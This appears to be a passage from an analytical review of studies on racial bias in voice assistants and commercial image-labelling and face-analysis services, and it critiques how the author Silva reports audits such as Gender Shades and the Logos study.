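The best evidence of harm from automated slights comes from voice assistants. Wenzel et al. (2023) recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology and told them they were testing a new assistant, but the researchers chose its replies by hand. They randomly gave each participant an assistant that failed on about 36% of requests, close to the error rate earlier research had found for Black speakers, or one that failed on about 7%. The frequent errors made Black participants more self-conscious and lowered their mood and self-esteem compared with white participants. Black participants also rated the error-prone assistant lower, at 4.46 on average against 5.30 for the better one. White participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

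Both groups heard the same scripted mistakes, so the assistant's ability to understand Black speech cannot explain the difference. The mistakes had no racial content. "I didn't understand what you said" probably hurt Black participants more because they had heard it before, from people as well as machines. This supports Pierce's idea that a slight hurts more because of the history behind it, although a single session cannot show how the harm builds up over years.

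In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States, including Black, Latino and Native American participants, about their longer experience with speech recognition. The technology had made 53.5% of them feel excluded on cultural, ethnic or racial grounds, and about half said they sometimes gave up on it when it failed. Many blamed themselves even though they knew the developers had not had them in mind. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one participant in Atlanta. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also get annoyed with voice assistants, so it cannot show how much of the distress comes from belonging to a group that the software serves badly.

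Researchers have begun to combine audits with studies of users. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) audits AI companions that have racial identities and studies how people interpret them, on the grounds that an audit alone cannot show whether users notice stereotypes or object to them.

Silva's cases mostly involve pictures, and people may react to those differently than to misheard requests. Liang and Wassink cite research on women of colour at work, which found that ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, tend to produce shame and self-blame, while more obvious ones produce anger at the offender. If the same holds for software, a person whose face the camera misses may wonder what they did wrong, while a person labelled a gorilla will be angry with Google. Silva already classes the first case as a microinvalidation and the second as a microinsult. An experiment like Wenzel's, using mislabelled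 photographs instead of misheard requests, could test whether this distinction matches what people feel.

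## What did the tests of image-labelling services find?

Only one of the three texts, the *Logos* study, contains its own measurements. Silva and Mintz found large differences between the labelling services and several labels that were wrong about the culture shown in a photograph. The most important result for Silva's argument is that Google labelled Black women's hair as a wig, but this is reported without a number.

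### Sixteen thousand photographs

The team wrote a program that searched Shutterstock and Adobe Stock for each of the four nationalities and saved 2,000 preview pictures from each site, or 4,000 per nationality. They sent every picture to the Google, IBM and Microsoft labelling services and collected the labels.

The researchers then turned the results into networks. Each picture and each label is a dot, and a line joins a picture to every label it received. A layout program pulls linked dots together and pushes the rest apart, so pictures with many labels in common end up near each other. A second calculation divides the network into clusters of dots that have many links to each other and few to the rest. They also made versions with the photographs in place of the dots to see what each cluster contained.

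Food, nature and people formed clusters in all four sets. Each country also had its own cluster: carnival for Brazil, decorative tiles for Portugal, the city for Austria and money for Nigeria. These clusters reflect what photographers upload for sale, and a few busy photographers can create one. Silva and Mintz report that prolific albums skewed the Nigerian and Austrian sets. They did not count the photographers behind each set, so the money cluster might reflect a common idea of Nigeria or one studio's pictures of banknotes.

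### What the label counts show

The team counted how many different labels each service used across each set of 4,000 pictures.

| Service | Austrian | Brazilian | Nigerian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 317 | 561 | 485 | 501 |
| IBM | 1,632 | 2,044 | 1,846 | 1,991 |
| Google | 2,037 | 2,170 | 1,145 | 1,992 |

Microsoft used far fewer labels than IBM or Google, so quite different pictures shared the same labels and its label networks were dense, with few distinct clusters. IBM and Google used similar numbers of labels in most sets, but Google's formed tighter clusters, which suggests a more specialised vocabulary. Google had labels for individual dog breeds, including the lagotto romagnolo and the cão da serra de Aires. A larger vocabulary is not necessarily more accurate, because the count includes wrong labels.

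The oddest result is that Google used only 53% as many labels for the Nigerian pictures as for the Brazilian ones (1,145 against 2,170), compared with 90% for IBM and 86% for Microsoft. If the Nigerian pictures had simply shown fewer kinds of things, all three services' label counts should have fallen by roughly the same proportion. Google's much larger drop suggests that its vocabulary may have been less detailed for Nigerian subjects than for Brazilian ones, which would fit Silva's argument well.

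Repetitive pictures could also explain some or all of the gap, because they reduce the label count more for a service that uses specialised labels. If 500 near-identical pictures from one studio replaced 500 pictures of different dogs, Google would lose dozens of breed names from its count, while a service that labelled every dog "dog" would lose at most one label. Large albums did skew the Nigerian set.

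The Austrian results are another reason for caution. Microsoft used only 57% as many labels on the Austrian set as on the Brazilian one, compared with 94% for Google, but this probably doesn't mean that Microsoft neglects Austrians. Silva and Mintz comment on Microsoft's low totals but not on the Nigerian gap. Finding the cause would require listing what a sample of pictures from each country shows and checking how much of it each service named.

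### Custard tarts, wigs and turbans

The researchers also looked closely at small groups of pictures showing something specific to one culture. One group was three photographs of the *pastel de nata*, a Portuguese custard tart. Google's labels included "custard tart" and "pastel". IBM labelled the tarts "brioche" and "Yorkshire pudding", which have a similar shape, and Microsoft called them doughnuts.

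While browsing photographs of Black women, the team also noticed that Google consistently labelled women with curly hair or turbans "wig". It labelled the turbans of women from Bahia, in north-eastern Brazil, "Dastar", the name of a turban worn by Sikhs. In the Nigerian set, Google often labelled headwear "fashion accessory", which leaves out its religious and traditional meaning. The labels "Tradition" and "Ceremony", which convey some of that meaning, appeared more often with the Bahian turbans.

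The examples Silva and Mintz print show that Google wrongly applied the label "wig" to pictures of Black women, but their only indication of how often this happened is the word "consistently". They do not report how many pictures of Black women they examined, how many received the label, or whether any of the women really were wearing wigs. They could have counted, because their spreadsheet let them pull up every picture with a given label. They also made no comparison with white women who had curly hair or covered heads, so they do not show whether Google made the same mistake with white women.

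Silva's explanation is that Google had trained its model on pictures of white people in afro wigs. This is plausible, because a model would learn to connect big curls with the word "wig" if they mostly appeared together in its training data. But Silva did not test the idea, and Google did not disclose its training pictures. The training set might instead have had too little curly hair of any kind, which a company would fix by adding pictures. Or the list of labels might have lacked a word for curly hair, in which case the company would need to add one.

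Silva's source for the "wig" label is the team's 2019 workshop report. He says the team concluded there that the services favour an appearance of cultural neutrality, with generic categories far more prominent than specific terms. "Fashion accessory" is one such category. Google's dog breed labels are an exception, and they show that the company could be specific about some subjects.

### The audits Silva cites

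Silva relies on other researchers for figures on how often software fails Black people. Their results mostly support him, but he misreports some of them.

The best-known test is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini's experience with the white mask helped to prompt her research. They tested three commercial services that guess whether a face is male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale. The table gives the error rates, with the three lighter and three darker skin types grouped together.

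| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women even among the South African portraits, which showed people with light and dark skin in pictures of similar quality, so poorer photographs from the African parliaments do not fully explain the gap. Skin colour alone does not explain it either, since Face++ did about as well on darker men as on lighter ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin often goes with facial features, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that may have been rare in the training data.

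Silva makes several mistakes about this study. The parliamentary portraits were a test set, but he describes them as a training set. He also writes that the two women built a more accurate system than the companies had, though the paper reports no new system. He says the companies had trained their software on two collections of mostly light-skinned faces, but those were public benchmarks, and the companies did not disclose what they had trained on. Finally, the study tested guesses about gender but not age. Its figures still show that the software failed darker-skinned women, but they do not establish the cause, which Silva's table of cases gives as an insufficient database.

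*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the follow-up, shows that publicity can prompt companies to improve. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months and had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse on the same portraits, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, the company Silva commends for withdrawing its diversity app. The speed of the improvement supports Silva's view that the companies had neglected the problem rather than found it too hard. However, because the retest used the same portraits, it cannot show how far the improvement extended to other faces.

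Lauren Rhue, an American business-school researcher, tested emotion-reading software on 400 official portraits of players in the NBA, the American basketball league. She used these portraits because the men were alike in age, clothing and pose. Her article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, compares two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same score for smiling but rated Collison's expression 27% angry and Hayward's 0.13%. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's software rated Black players three times as contemptuous.

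Silva reports the overall result correctly but leaves out a difference between the services. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, found that the racial gap in Microsoft's ratings disappeared as players smiled more broadly, whereas Face++ still rated Black players as angrier however much they smiled. Microsoft's software seems to have rated Black players more negatively only when their expressions were ambiguous.

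Silva's table states that self-driving cars are more likely to run over Black people, which is his most alarming case and also his weakest. He describes the study behind it as a test of eight systems used in such cars, but *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight research models on photographs of street scenes. The models had to draw a box around each pedestrian, and the researchers scored them on how well these boxes matched boxes drawn by people. The average score was 59.2% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 54.6% for darker-skinned ones.

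The gap depended heavily on how exact the box had to be. Under a strict rule, the scores were 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people, but under a looser one they were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models therefore detected both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A car needs to know where a pedestrian is, but these results fall far short of showing that it would hit more Black people.

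The test set also had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues calculate that they would need about 4,000, along with 12,000 lighter-skinned ones, to confirm a gap of five points. All eight models did worse on the darker-skinned group, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so the eight results are not independent.

One of their experiments bears on Silva's explanation of such failures. The training pictures contained about three and a half times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones. Without adding any pictures, the researchers tripled the weight given to mistakes on darker-skinned people during training. The score for that group rose from 51.8% to 53.9%, and the score for lighter-skinned people rose from 54.6% to 55.8%. The differences are small, but they suggest that some failures blamed on insufficient data come from choices about which errors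 matter, as Nina da Hora argues.

### A controlled test of labels

The *Logos* study compared whatever pictures the image banks offered. For *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) used 597 portraits of Asian, Black, Latino and white people, all in the same grey T-shirt and a similar neutral pose. They sent the portraits to Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and two smaller companies, Clarifai and Imagga. Because the clothing and setting were constant, differences in the labels are much easier to connect with the person's race or gender.

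Clarifai and IBM were less likely to label a person's gender correctly if the person was Black. Clarifai also gave Black people fewer labels such as "attractive" and "pretty". The other four services showed no significant disadvantage for Black people on gender, but this does not always mean they were accurate. Imagga labelled nearly everyone a man and correctly identified only one of the 307 women.

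Silva and Mintz had asked why the Black women in their pictures received no label for curly hair. In the audit, Kyriakou and colleagues reproduce one portrait of a Black woman that Amazon, Clarifai and Imagga all labelled "Afro". Google listed parts of her face and did not mention a wig. The portrait shows that other companies' services had a label for hair like hers, but a single portrait cannot contradict the *Logos* finding.

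### What has changed since

Nobody can now repeat the *Logos* comparison in full, because IBM closed its image-labelling service in 2021. Google told developers in 2020 that its service would stop labelling people "man" or "woman", and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw features that guessed emotion, gender and age from faces. These changes removed some of the outputs that the audits had criticised, though Google's did not concern hair. They are not evidence that the software became better at analysing Black faces.

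Newer models can describe a picture in a sentence or answer questions about it, so researchers have had to change their tests. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measures bias by gender, race, age and skin tone in small open models, including versions of Qwen and LLaVA. It treats skin tone and race separately, which is useful because people of the same race can have very different skin tones. It does not cover hair or dress, so it cannot show whether a current model would still mistake a Bahian turban for a Sikh one.

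*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) audits a large public collection of web images and captions that developers use for training. Its authors had a model write new captions for pictures of people, then searched those captions for words connected with crime. Such words appeared in only 0.1% to 0.3% of captions, and some had an innocent explanation, such as text visible in the picture. The authors found it hard to tell whether bias came from the data or from the model that described it, even though they had access to the pictures, which Silva did not have when he tried to explain the "wig" label.
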